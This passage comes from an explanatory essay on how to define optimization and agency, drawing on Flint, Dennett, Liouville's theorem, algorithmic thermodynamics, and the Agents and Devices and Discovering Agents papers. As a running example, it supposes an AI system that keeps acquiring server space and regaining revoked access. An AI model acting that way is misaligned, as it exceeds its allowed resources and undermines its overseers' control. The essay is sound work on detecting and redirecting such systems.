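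*Retargetability* measures how small a change would make the system pursue a different target equally well. Changing a few memory cells can make the vase robot take the vase somewhere else, or make a robot that pushes a ball downhill carry it to the highest point instead. No microscopic change can redirect a ball in a valley, because someone would have to dig a new valley. Nudging the ball over a ridge into the next valley doesn't count, since every other starting point still leads where it did before. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

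Whether a disturbance counts as small depends on the unit of measurement, which the describer chooses. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who would rather define optimization by the computation a system performs, objected that flicking a switch is a tiny change that can turn a strong optimizer into a non-optimizer. He thought we would already have to know which part does the optimizing to measure disturbances in a useful way. The unit hardly matters for Flint's comparison, because redirecting the robot takes a smaller change than reshaping the valley whether we count atoms moved, energy used or bits changed. It matters more for a language model that does something quite different when its user types one new sentence. The user has retargeted the system with a few dozen characters if its boundary includes the prompt, but hasn't changed the system at all if the boundary includes only the model's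 weights.

Retargetability also brings both a benefit and a risk for anyone who may have to correct an AI system. The system's owner could give it a better goal by changing a few memory cells, but an attacker or an accident could change the same cells and leave it with a worse goal.

### Redrawing the basin, the target and the boundary

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. The cap keeps water inside the bottle, and there are far fewer ways for water to be inside a bottle than to be anywhere at all. Flint replies that the cap only keeps the water where it already was. The basin and the target are the same set, and if someone moves a molecule outside, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

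One reader, in comments posted under the essay, thought this verdict came from Flint's choice of basin. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Every water molecule will eventually hit the cap and end up in the bottle, which looks like a clear case of an optimizing system. But the system fails the definition if the basin includes only states with all the water already inside, as Flint defined it, and passes if the basin includes all possible positions of the water, even though the bottle is the same in both cases.

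A simple repair is to use the standard definition from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which the basin consists of *all* the states from which the system ends up in the target. The ordinary cap then fails because the water ends up inside only if it is already there, while the one-way cap passes because the water ends up inside from every state. The describer no longer chooses the basin, although it still depends on her target and her state space.

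The choice of target causes more trouble. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimizing system, because a nudge moves it to a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. (Later in the essay he mistakenly gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that counts as a target set. A limit cycle in the usual sense draws in nearby paths, which an undisturbed orbit doesn't do.) The same reader proposed another target, burnt debris on the Earth's surface. With that target, a satellite behaves much like the ball in the valley, because slight air resistance slows it and brings it down from a wide range of orbits.

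The choice of boundary matters too. Many satellites carry thrusters that push them back into their orbits. If the boundary includes the thrusters, the satellite optimizes for its orbit and air resistance is a disturbance. But air resistance is what optimizes if the target is junk on the ground, and the thrusters then count as the disturbance. Two engineers using these two descriptions will still agree about when the satellite comes down.

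Flint's billiard table has a target if its state space includes velocities. Wherever someone moves a ball while the others are bouncing around, friction brings every ball to rest, and "all balls at rest" is a tiny part of that state space. Flint says the table has no target and no robust dimensions because moving one ball changes where they all stop, but that applies to the balls' positions, not their velocities. A reader suggested instead that the table optimizes for getting all the balls into the pockets, since they would probably all drop in eventually on a frictionless table, and that friction is a disturbance that happens to prevent this. That goes too far, because if we could set aside whatever prevents an outcome, we would also have to say that a brick on a table is optimizing for reaching the floor.

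If any target is allowed, optimizing systems are everywhere. A metal bar counts as one because heat spreads through it until the temperature is even, however the heat was distributed at the start. Flint accepts that a galaxy with a large black hole in the middle also counts, and says that his definition therefore isn't yet a good account of agency. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts this kind of result too, and treats attractors as optimizers, though less interesting ones than agents. One commenter thought that in practice, whether a system counts depends mostly on whether the target set seems like a natural class to the observer, which depends on what she has seen before. People have seen many houses, so "a house that matches the plan" seems like a target to them in a way that "these bricks in exactly these places" does not.

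### Does the liver make money?

Filan also asked about the liver, which Yudkowsky's measure might count as optimizing for a person's income, because a person trying to get rich would soon stop earning without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, of which the liver is a necessary part, but that there is in general no answer to which part is doing the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. His advice is to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

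Filan replied that he had asked a slightly different question, which was whether a liver optimizes for *income*. He thinks it does not, though he thinks it clearly is an optimizer, since it performs various tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable. If he is right, Flint has discarded an answerable question.

*Optimizer*, another page by Dovetail, offers a partial way to find an optimizer. If two states of the world differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, that is good evidence for attributing the optimization to that region. But the liver passes this test, because a person with a working liver earns money and a person without one doesn't. Retargetability better distinguishes the brain from the liver. A fairly small change in someone's brain could make her work just as hard at giving money away. Changes to her liver can make her earn less, but none will make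 her pursue a different goal with the same skill.

This also helps with AI systems made of several parts. Suppose a language model, a search tool and a scheduling program together keep acquiring more space on the engineer's servers. She may never find out which of them is "the optimizer", but she can find out which one to remove to stop the expansion and which one to change to redirect it. She has to watch for backups, because if two schedulers can each do the job, removing only one changes nothing. *Optimizer* mentions stranger cases, in which changing any single part leads to optimization but changing several together doesn't, so testing parts one at a time isn't always enough.

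Flint's answer therefore dissolves the question for the engineer, who still has guidance for every decision she has to make. It works less well for a court. If one company supplied the model and another the scheduler, and removing either would have prevented the damage, the judge still has to divide the blame, but Flint's definition implies only that the whole system was optimizing.

### Scores that grow without limit

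The natural way to quantify Flint's definition is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target set's size. A system that moves from any of eight states into one scores 3 bits. A commenter noticed that this score is easy to inflate. If we add ten binary variables to the description and stipulate that each resets to zero after every step, the system moves from any of 8,192 states into one and scores 13 bits. With a hundred such variables, it would score 103 bits.

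We could reply that every variable must correspond to something physical. This rules out invented variables, which are the worst abuse, but not the commenter's second example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. That variable is physical, and giving it more memory raises the score. A computer that wipes 64 gigabytes of memory at startup scores more than 500 billion bits. Steering the pieces on a chessboard into one exact position scores at most about 166 bits, because they have fewer than 10⁵⁰ legal arrangements.

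The 500 billion bits are real. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, so wiping a memory does squeeze many physical states into few. But it squeezes something nobody cares about. We therefore can't tell which of two systems is more powerful in any sense that matters to people by adding up contraction over every variable, even if all the variables are physical.

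The commenter suggested choosing the state space by simplicity, but expected the result to still depend on what the observer finds simple. He hoped for a theorem that would limit this dependence, but nobody in the discussion had one for optimization. Such a theorem exists for the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, where two observers who use different programming languages disagree by at most a constant.

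Another difficulty is that some goals have no target set. A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed she reaches. Several commenters therefore wanted to replace the target set with an ordering of states, so that a system optimizes if it keeps moving up the ordering despite disturbances. Flint first answered that every system would then be an optimizing system, because we can always invent an ordering that the system climbs. Requiring the ordering to be simple might help, but he thought this seemed "quite dicey".

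"Every system" is too strong. Ngo replied with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If the rock is moved outside the box, nothing else happens, so the only ordering that fits naturally ranks all states equally, which corresponds to a target set that contains every state. A frictionless pendulum is also an exception, because it keeps returning to the same states, and no state can rank above itself. But a system that never repeats a state will move up some ordering, even if only the one that ranks later states higher.

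Flint came to think that orderings could work if we could measure how tightly a system's movement is constrained relative to its basin. The measure should be zero for the rock, and almost zero for an ordering by disorder, since most states are about equally disordered. He didn't have such a measure, and he noted that one based on peaks in the ordering would fail for the traveller, whose ordering has no peak.

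The definition can also miss things that most people would call optimizers. One commenter described a program that minimizes a function by deriving a formula for its slope and solving for where the slope is zero, all in a single calculation. The program has no running estimate to disturb, and it doesn't get closer to the answer over time. Its output ends up correct whatever was previously stored in the memory location where it is written, but counting the program as an optimizer for that reason would mean counting every program that overwrites a number.

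### Liouville's theorem and the missing heat

A more basic objection is that Flint presents an optimizing system as physically closed, but in classical mechanics no closed system can move from a large set of detailed states into a smaller one.

The reason is *Liouville's theorem*. To describe a particle moving along a line, we need its position q and its momentum p, so we can draw each of its states as a point on a plane. A range of possible states is then a patch on the plane. The total energy, written H, determines how every point moves:

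dq/dt = ∂H/∂p  and  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The patch's area grows or shrinks at a rate given by how fast the flow spreads in the q direction plus how fast it spreads in the p direction. These two rates are ∂²H/∂q∂p and −∂²H/∂p∂q, which always add up to zero, so the patch can stretch or bend but its area stays the same. For example, if particles drift freely, the faster ones get ahead and a square patch becomes a parallelogram of equal area. For a system of more particles, there are more dimensions, and volume stays the same instead of area.

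It follows that if every state in a basin ends up in a target set, the target set must have at least as much volume as the basin. Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin. The ball in the valley seems to meet this requirement only because we have left out most of the system. Friction transfers the ball's energy to the atoms of the ball, the ground and the air. Two balls that start in different places converge to the same position and velocity, but they leave those atoms moving differently, so the states of the whole system remain distinct.

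Flint considers the related problem that everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays into a uniform gas. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to a certain time. *Defining optimization* notes that many physical systems eventually spread out over all their possible states, so optimization may be a temporary property. A time limit deals with eventual decay but not with Liouville's theorem, since a closed system conserves phase-space volume from the first instant. A power source isn't enough either. A commenter pointed out that the system also needs somewhere to send its disorder, and that it must get rid of at least one bit of disorder for each bit of optimization.

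In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), Daniel C worked out where the disorder can go. Suppose a coin may show heads or tails, and a machine has to make it show heads. Since the laws of physics are reversible, the two starting states can't become the same final state, so something other than the coin must differ afterwards. The machine could use energy to move the difference into the surroundings as heat. It could also look at the coin, record what it saw and turn the coin over if necessary, which leaves the difference in its memory. If it already had a record of how the coin lay, it could turn the coin over if necessary without adding disorder anywhere, because that record already distinguishes the two starting states.

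The one-way bottle cap is a version of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper who lets gas molecules through in one direction only. Daniel C explains that the demon has to remember which side each molecule came from, so its memory fills up as the gas becomes more orderly. A plain plastic cap has no such memory and no power source, so it can't collect the water as the reader imagined, although a machine that used energy could.

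Convergence can also appear in a closed system if we use *coarse-graining*, which treats many detailed states as one. How much convergence we find depends on how we group the states. If a tray of 100 coins, all showing heads, is shaken until the coins are thoroughly mixed, the number of heads will usually be between 45 and 55. This target range contains 73% of all possible sequences of heads and tails, so reaching it scores less than half a bit if we count exact sequences. If we count only how many coins show heads, the target contains 11 of 101 possibilities and scores 3.2 bits.

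Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because he counts detailed states and nearly all of them are close to maximum disorder. A commenter would rather count coarse states, because those are the ones people care about, and by that count the universe would be a much stronger optimizer. Their conclusions differ because they count different states, not because either is mistaken about the universe.

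### An entropy that doesn't depend on beliefs

Daniel C thinks at least part of optimization should not depend on an observer. Entropy is supposed to indicate how much work a system can still do. Calculating it under the ordinary definition requires a probability distribution over the system's states, and different people may have different distributions. But Maxwell's demon doesn't gain free memory when a bystander changes his beliefs about what its memory contains.

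His alternative comes from Ebtekar and Hutter's *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023), which builds on work by the computer scientist Péter Gács. We divide the state space into small cells and give each a binary label. If the cells have equal volumes, the entropy of a state is the length of the shortest program that prints its cell's label. A gas with all its particles in one place has low entropy, because a short program can print the same coordinates repeatedly. For a well-mixed gas, the shortest program is about as long as the label. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for this entropy and a version of Landauer's principle.

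The amount of memory the demon can still use doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about it. Suppose the demon has 1,000 bits of memory and has filled 600 of them. If the record has no pattern, 400 bits are left for further work. If the record is "01" repeated 300 times, the demon could in principle replace it with a short program and have nearly the whole memory available again.

Daniel C also gives a good explanation of why entropy seemed subjective. Someone who learns what is in the demon's memory stores that knowledge physically, in her brain or a notebook. She can use it to clear the memory without producing heat, just as the machine with a record of the coin could. The demon can do more with her help than without it, so the apparent difference of opinion about entropy reflects a physical difference between the two situations.

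Some choices remain. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, though Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the difference is small for any realistic pair of computers. Their theorems also assume a division into cells in which the chance of moving to any other cell depends only on the present cell. This condition excludes many divisions, but someone still has to choose one that meets it. No general method can find the shortest program for every label, so in practice we can usually calculate only an upper limit on its length.

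This entropy also doesn't specify a target. A gas squeezed into the left half of a box has practically the same entropy as one squeezed into the right half. Someone who knew an AI system's free memory, energy supply and information about the world could put an upper bound on how much it can steer, but would still not know what it was steering toward, which is usually what people who worry about AI want to know.

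### What a change of coordinates leaves alone

Changing coordinates is the mildest kind of redescription, since it gives every state a new label without merging, splitting or adding any. Some of the facts about a system's movement survive it completely. Take a system with a single variable x, which moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero:

dx/dt = −x

After time t, a system that started at x₀ is at x₀e⁻ᵗ. Every starting point leads towards zero, so zero is an attractor and the whole line is its basin. After 5 units of time, any range of starting points has shrunk by a factor of e⁵ (about 148), or 7.2 bits, at a constant rate of 1.44 bits per unit of time. The system has a *Lyapunov exponent* of −1. A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average rate at which neighboring paths move apart, and a negative exponent means they come together.

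Now suppose that another observer labels each state y = x + x³. The range from −1 to 1 becomes the range from −2 to 2, which is twice as long, but the labels very close to zero hardly change. For her, the same movement therefore contracts the range by one bit more. A third observer keeps x and adds ten dummy bits that can start in any state and then reset to zero.

| Time | Using x | Using y = x + x³ | Using x and ten dummy bits |
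|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 bits | 8.2 bits | 17.2 bits |
| 10 | 14.4 bits | 15.4 bits | 24.4 bits |
| 20 | 28.9 bits | 29.9 bits | 38.9 bits |

The second observer's extra bit doesn't grow over time, so she finds the same long-run rate as the first. More generally, if a smooth relabelling stretches no part of the region more than k times as much as any other part, it changes the total by at most log₂(k) bits. Here the stretching varies between 1 and 4, so the limit is 2 bits. Smooth relabellings also don't change which states are attractors or which starting states lead to them.

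The relabelling has to be smooth in both directions. If an observer uses y = x³, the equation becomes dy/dt = −3y and the rate triples, because this relabelling compresses distances near zero without limit. Zero is still the attractor, and its basin is still the whole line. The observers also need to use the same clock, since the rate depends on the unit of time.

A smooth relabelling can, however, change the *size* of a set. For example, the range from −0.01 to 0.01 is 1% of the range from −1 to 1, but a smooth relabelling can stretch it to 99%. Two observers will therefore agree that a target set lies inside its basin, but may disagree about whether the target set is a small part of the basin, as Flint requires.

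The volume in Liouville's theorem, which is physics' preferred measure of size, doesn't help much in grounding optimization. It is a good candidate for the role that absolute zero plays for temperature, since nobody has to choose it to suit a purpose. But a set of states in a closed system never contracts by this measure, and the system's Lyapunov exponents add up to zero. The volume isn't a useful baseline for outcomes either. Flint notes that most arrangements of the atoms in a patch of forest would give a hazy gas, so a tree and a boulder are both astronomically improbable.

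Adding a dummy variable, unlike changing coordinates, changes the state space. In the table, the ten dummy bits add ten bits once and don't change the rate for x. But if someone keeps filling them with noise, they add at most ten bits at every reset. Observers who track different variables can therefore find different total rates, even if they agree about each variable they both track.

The engineer can still use Flint's definition if she chooses her variables based on what could go wrong. She could track which accounts the AI system can use, then revoke a password or stop a process on a test copy of the servers and see whether the same access comes back. Her colleague may prefer other variables, including some in which nothing converges. If the access comes back every time, he will see that too, as long as his variables record who has access.

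## Grounding optimization in what predicts the system best

Physics alone doesn't determine which target an observer should assign to a system, but she can try several and keep the one that best predicts what the system does next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of beliefs and desires on this idea. His account applies to optimization because saying what a system wants means assigning it a target.

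### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a system, which the forum writer jbkjr (2021) summarizes in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. Someone who takes the *physical stance* calculates what the system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most of us predict what a computer will do when we press a key. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then she predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires, given those beliefs.

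A chess player uses the intentional stance against a program whose code she has never seen. She assumes it wants to win and knows the rules, so she expects it to take her undefended queen. But Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says the stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of an opponent's legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a man believes something is a plain fact about what is inside him, like whether he has a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether he has style. Dennett thinks beliefs are objective, but that an observer can find them only by trying the intentional stance and checking whether it works. In his view, if the stance reliably predicts what a system does, that is enough for the system to have beliefs and desires.

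On this view even a thermostat has a few beliefs and desires, but they are hardly about temperature, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to other sensors and switches. A household robot with cameras and several ways of checking the temperature would be much harder to repurpose without rebuilding it. The more ways a system has of sensing and affecting its surroundings, the fewer targets an observer can plausibly attribute to it, although behavior alone never narrows them to one.

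### Real patterns

If a system has goals because an observer predicts it well by assuming them, one could object that the goals exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett's reply in *Real Patterns* starts from six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black bars, but random errors changed some dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some shorter description reproduces the picture exactly, errors included, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

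He suggests describing the bars and then listing the wrong dots. Each dot's position takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90 bits and the saving is large. In two of the pictures, however, a quarter of the dots are wrong, and listing all 225 positions would take about 2,250 bits, which is worse than sending every dot. A code based on three dots in four following the bars encodes the picture in about 730 bits. The pattern is therefore real in these pictures too, though someone who tried only the list would conclude that it wasn't. In the noisiest picture, the errors hide the bars completely, and describing them saves nothing.

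Whether people notice a pattern depends on their eyes and training. Dennett points out that if someone wrote the same dots as hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone would see the pattern, though it would still be there. The length of any shortest description depends on the choice of programming language. That choice could easily cancel out the 170 bits saved in the noisier pictures, but it matters less as the record gets longer.

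Observers also differ in what they want from a description. Dennett notes that for some purposes it is enough to know that a picture shows bars with 25% noise, without knowing which dots are wrong. Which of two descriptions is better depends on what data the observer has, how much computing she can do and how much accuracy she will give up for brevity. Once these are fixed, which one is better is a fact that she can get wrong. For data from a repeatable random process, there is a method for building the smallest model with all the available predictive power, according to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, though nobody had yet proved that only one such model exists.

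Dennett's argument therefore supports only the claim that agency has parameters. As jbkjr puts it, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well a given observer can model it as one. In a later review of the post, Flint says its real point is that there is no fact of the matter about whether anything, ourselves included, really is an agent. That summary omits the objective half of the position, which Dennett was trying to defend.

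### The Martians

Dennett raises the hardest case himself, in a passage reproduced in *The intentional stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University. He imagines Martians who see stockbrokers and sell orders only as swarms of particles, but who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without having to treat anyone as wanting anything. This seems to imply that people have beliefs and desires only for observers with our limited abilities, but Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something.

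Suppose a broker wants to sell a thousand shares by noon. If her phone is dead, she will send an email, and if the network is down, she will walk across the street. The Martians can calculate what happens in each case, but they lack the description that covers all the cases, which is that she wants to sell the shares. That description is far shorter than a list of where every particle is. By the standard of *Real Patterns*, her desire is therefore real regardless of who is observing her.

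But Dennett also ties having beliefs to being a system that the intentional stance predicts well, and jbkjr takes this to mean that a system is an agent for an observer who has no other equally good way to predict it. By that standard, the Martians have no reason to call the broker an agent. The two standards agree when people watch other people but differ for the Martians, because only the second depends on how fast the observer can calculate.

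The first seems to me more useful for AI. If the engineer had a perfect simulator of the system on her servers, she would no longer need to mention its goals to predict it. But the system would still acquire access by whatever route was open, and saying so would still be the shortest way to describe its behavior to the night shift.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Observers usually know less than the Martians, and an observer can also know less than the system she is watching. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski calls what she sees in that case *Vingean agency*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict someone smarter than you. In Demski's example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can't predict her actions, but he expects them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. So he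 can predict the outcome more easily than the steps that lead to it.

An amateur watching a strong chess program is in Bob's position. If he guesses each move correctly half the time, his chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion, yet he can be 99% sure that the program will beat him.

Bob doesn't much need a separate account of Alice's beliefs, because he doesn't think she is wrong about anything. When Alice, who wants cheese, turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. Dennett's recipe needs both beliefs and desires, and it helps most with systems that know some things we don't and are mistaken about others.

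Demski points out that Vingean agency disappears if Bob learns enough to calculate what Alice will do. One reader didn't see why this was a problem. Someone who tracked every molecule of air could predict a balloon's rise without the concept of density, but that doesn't make density a worse concept. I think the reader is right about the concept, but Demski also worried that theorists of rational choice, who usually assume they already know every choice the agent would make, may never study agents from Bob's position. If Bob buys a faster computer, the chess program still beats its other opponents just as often. The purchase changes only whether he needs to think about winning to predict the program's moves.

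### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They call the question of whether a system is an agent observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently she can use each stance. To describe a system as a *device*, she gives a rule that turns its inputs into outputs. To describe it as an *agent*, she gives the function that it optimizes. She starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule to its behavior:

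P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to what the system did, and M_device is the same average for the device descriptions. A system can count as an agent even if it only reacts. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves doesn't search ahead, but its rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when cold" and "keep it warm" are equally simple.

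To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. An agent takes the shortest path to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at some rate. The table shows how many bits each kind of description needs to encode the triangle's moves, converted from natural logarithms. Each bit a description saves doubles the odds in its favor.

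| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 bits | 16 bits |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 29 bits | 66 bits |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 bits | 44 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 bits | 208 bits |

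Most people would probably give the same answers. The straight path to the magenta balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because few simple reactions would get the triangle there.

Some of the results depend on which descriptions the researchers allowed. Describing the triangle that changed targets as an agent takes only 44 bits if agents can switch goals partway. If they can't, it takes 133, and the device description does better. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one may be tempted to say the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but they tried only the four balloons as goals. The formula also has no option for "neither", so it gives the random triangle a 92% chance of being a device, although simply guessing among four moves would take 200 bits, fewer than either description.

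An observer can correct these faults by considering more descriptions. Her choice among them isn't arbitrary, since 44 bits is better than 133. Her starting odds matter less as evidence accumulates. If she had started out thinking agents a thousand times less likely than devices, she would be undecided about the magenta path but still almost certain that the triangle that switched balloons was an agent.

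Computing time is harder to deal with. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit in the program that describes a device halves the device's weight. But a program that contains a general-purpose planner and a goal is formally a device, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description that is longer by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the agent description can never have an advantage of much more than 1,000 bits, however long anyone watches the system.

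Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalizing slow programs, because planning takes a lot of computation. This creates the opposite problem: an agent description incurs no penalty for its planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest, as an example, counting the length of each goal twice, but they don't explain why the factor should be two. What the observer calls an agent depends partly on how heavily she penalizes computation, which is the same dependence that the Martian example showed.

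### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system allows at least one attribution of beliefs and goals. They assume that the theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She then imagines an environment that the system believes it is in, which may be quite different from the real one, and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible, though not necessarily the best, if no other behavior would give a better chance of at least one success in the imagined environment.

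For a deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same history, the proof uses an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behavior permanently removes its chance of success. That behavior is therefore the only optimal one. A system that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin can't be uniquely optimal in this way. If the actions are equally good, always choosing the same one would do just as well, and if one is better, tossing the coin is a mistake.

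McGregor and colleagues describe this as, in a sense, a no-go theorem for telling agents from other systems by their behavior. The more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether this can be done even in principle, and cites Orseau and colleagues as researchers who try. The theorem shows that consistency is not a test of agency, but Orseau and colleagues compare the lengths of descriptions instead. The goal "win at Go" shortens the description a great deal, while "do exactly what you do anyway" doesn't shorten it at all, because it has to include the whole behavior. McGregor and colleagues also doubt that the trivial goals would help anyone explain a real agent. They say their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and they suspect that a way to do so will come from studying agents with limited abilities.

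They also show that the beliefs we attribute to a system can depend on the goal we attribute to it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, and otherwise enters room Y without success. The rooms look the same. Button A brings a second success in X, and button B brings a first success in Y. A system that cares only about succeeding at least once should press B, since that guarantees a success, while pressing A leaves a 10% chance of none. Someone watching could reasonably say that the system believes it is in Y, although Y was unlikely. More exactly, it chooses the button that would be best if it had not yet succeeded. We can't tell what the system believes here without deciding what it wants.

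Whether random behavior is optimal also depends on the system's limits. A driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit may do best by deciding at random whether to take each one he reaches. So if we compare a system only with others that have no memory, random behavior can be uniquely optimal.

### Changing what actions do

A description may fit everything a system has done and still be wrong about why. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Orseau and colleagues' method could classify the rock as an agent that reduces the flow, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The method also can't tell whether a system is an agent from a single yes-or-no choice, because assuming a goal would not make the description of that choice any shorter. Kenton and colleagues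 propose that agents are systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips in the direction it didn't choose, left becomes the better choice. If she does both, right is better again. The mouse passes the test if it learns about such changes over repeated trials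 and switches direction accordingly.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

The result still depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat works as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes. This reasoning fits current language models less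 well, since they can respond to new information in a prompt while their weights stay fixed. The engineer could swap the effects of two commands on her test copy, mention the swap in a file that the AI system reads, and see whether the system uses the other command to get the same access.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. If we leave the cheese out of the model, their procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. But this smaller model is worse at predicting the mouse. Somebody using it would expect the mouse to keep going right after the experimenter moved the cheese to the left.

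Coarser variables sometimes give the right answer. In a common AI design, one part of the system, the critic, predicts rewards, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. If we count only the critic as an agent, we will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards. Kenton and colleagues avoid this mistake with a detailed model in which both parts are agents, but they get the expected answer from a coarse model that treats the whole system as one agent.

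The proof that the procedure finds the right agents relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. The procedure can also fail when agents share a goal. If a robot is trying to get a person what she wants, the procedure labels them as one agent. Checking whether an AI system is separate from the people it serves would therefore require a further test.

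### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues draw on Dennett and on Kenton and colleagues to argue that agency depends on a frame of reference. They start with a definition, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behavior to that goal. They then argue that an observer can judge each of these four conditions only by relying on a prior commitment.

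"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame, because an agent needs four properties and each of them depends on the frame. The first is a boundary. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The second is being the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. On Kenton and colleagues' account, this depends on the causal variables. The third is having a goal, but any behavior fits a goal if a reward function that gives zero to everything counts as one. The fourth is adapting to inputs. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. The paper describes its argument as philosophical and leaves a formal definition of a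 frame, and a proof, to later work.

They also call the choice behind each property arbitrary. This is right if it means that nothing in the system forces the choice on an observer, but the case is weak for at least two of the four properties if it means that every choice is equally good. The zero reward function is consistent with any behavior because it makes every move equally good, so it predicts nothing. Encoding the triangle's 66 steps to the blue balloon would take at least 132 bits with this function, compared with 121 if the triangle is treated as a device and 104 if it is treated as an agent with the balloons as possible goals. In the mouse example, one choice of causal variables leads to a correct prediction of an experiment and another leads to a wrong one.

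Applied to adaptivity, the two standards are useful for different questions. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the thermostat wouldn't change its rule if the heater began to cool the room. A buyer who wants a warm room only needs to know that the output changes, while someone wondering whether the device will get around an obstacle needs to know that the rule doesn't.

The boundary is the strongest example for Abel and colleagues, because no experiment can show whether the stick is part of the person. But we could equally say that the person and the person with the stick are two systems, and that choosing a boundary specifies which one we are asking about. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. It must then rest on the three properties for which some choices are better than others.

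A property can also vary with the frame without changing whether something is an agent. A rock that stays put whatever happens around it doesn't adapt to anything, so by their definition it isn't an agent, whichever goal we attribute to it.

Even if we choose the frame that predicts best, the choice still depends on the observer's data, her computing power and the errors she can tolerate. But she can't choose these as freely as she chooses her words. The engineer can't decide to have the Martians' computers, and if her colleague has the same logs and machines, they can settle which of their descriptions predicts better by trying both on next week's logs.

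### The comparison with temperature

Temperature also depends on a coarse description, and it obeys exact laws. In a simple gas, it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms' random motion. Somebody who listed the position and velocity of every atom wouldn't need it. If we ignore which atom is where and keep only the pressure P, the volume V, the number of atoms N and the temperature T, then for a thin enough gas:

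PV = NkT

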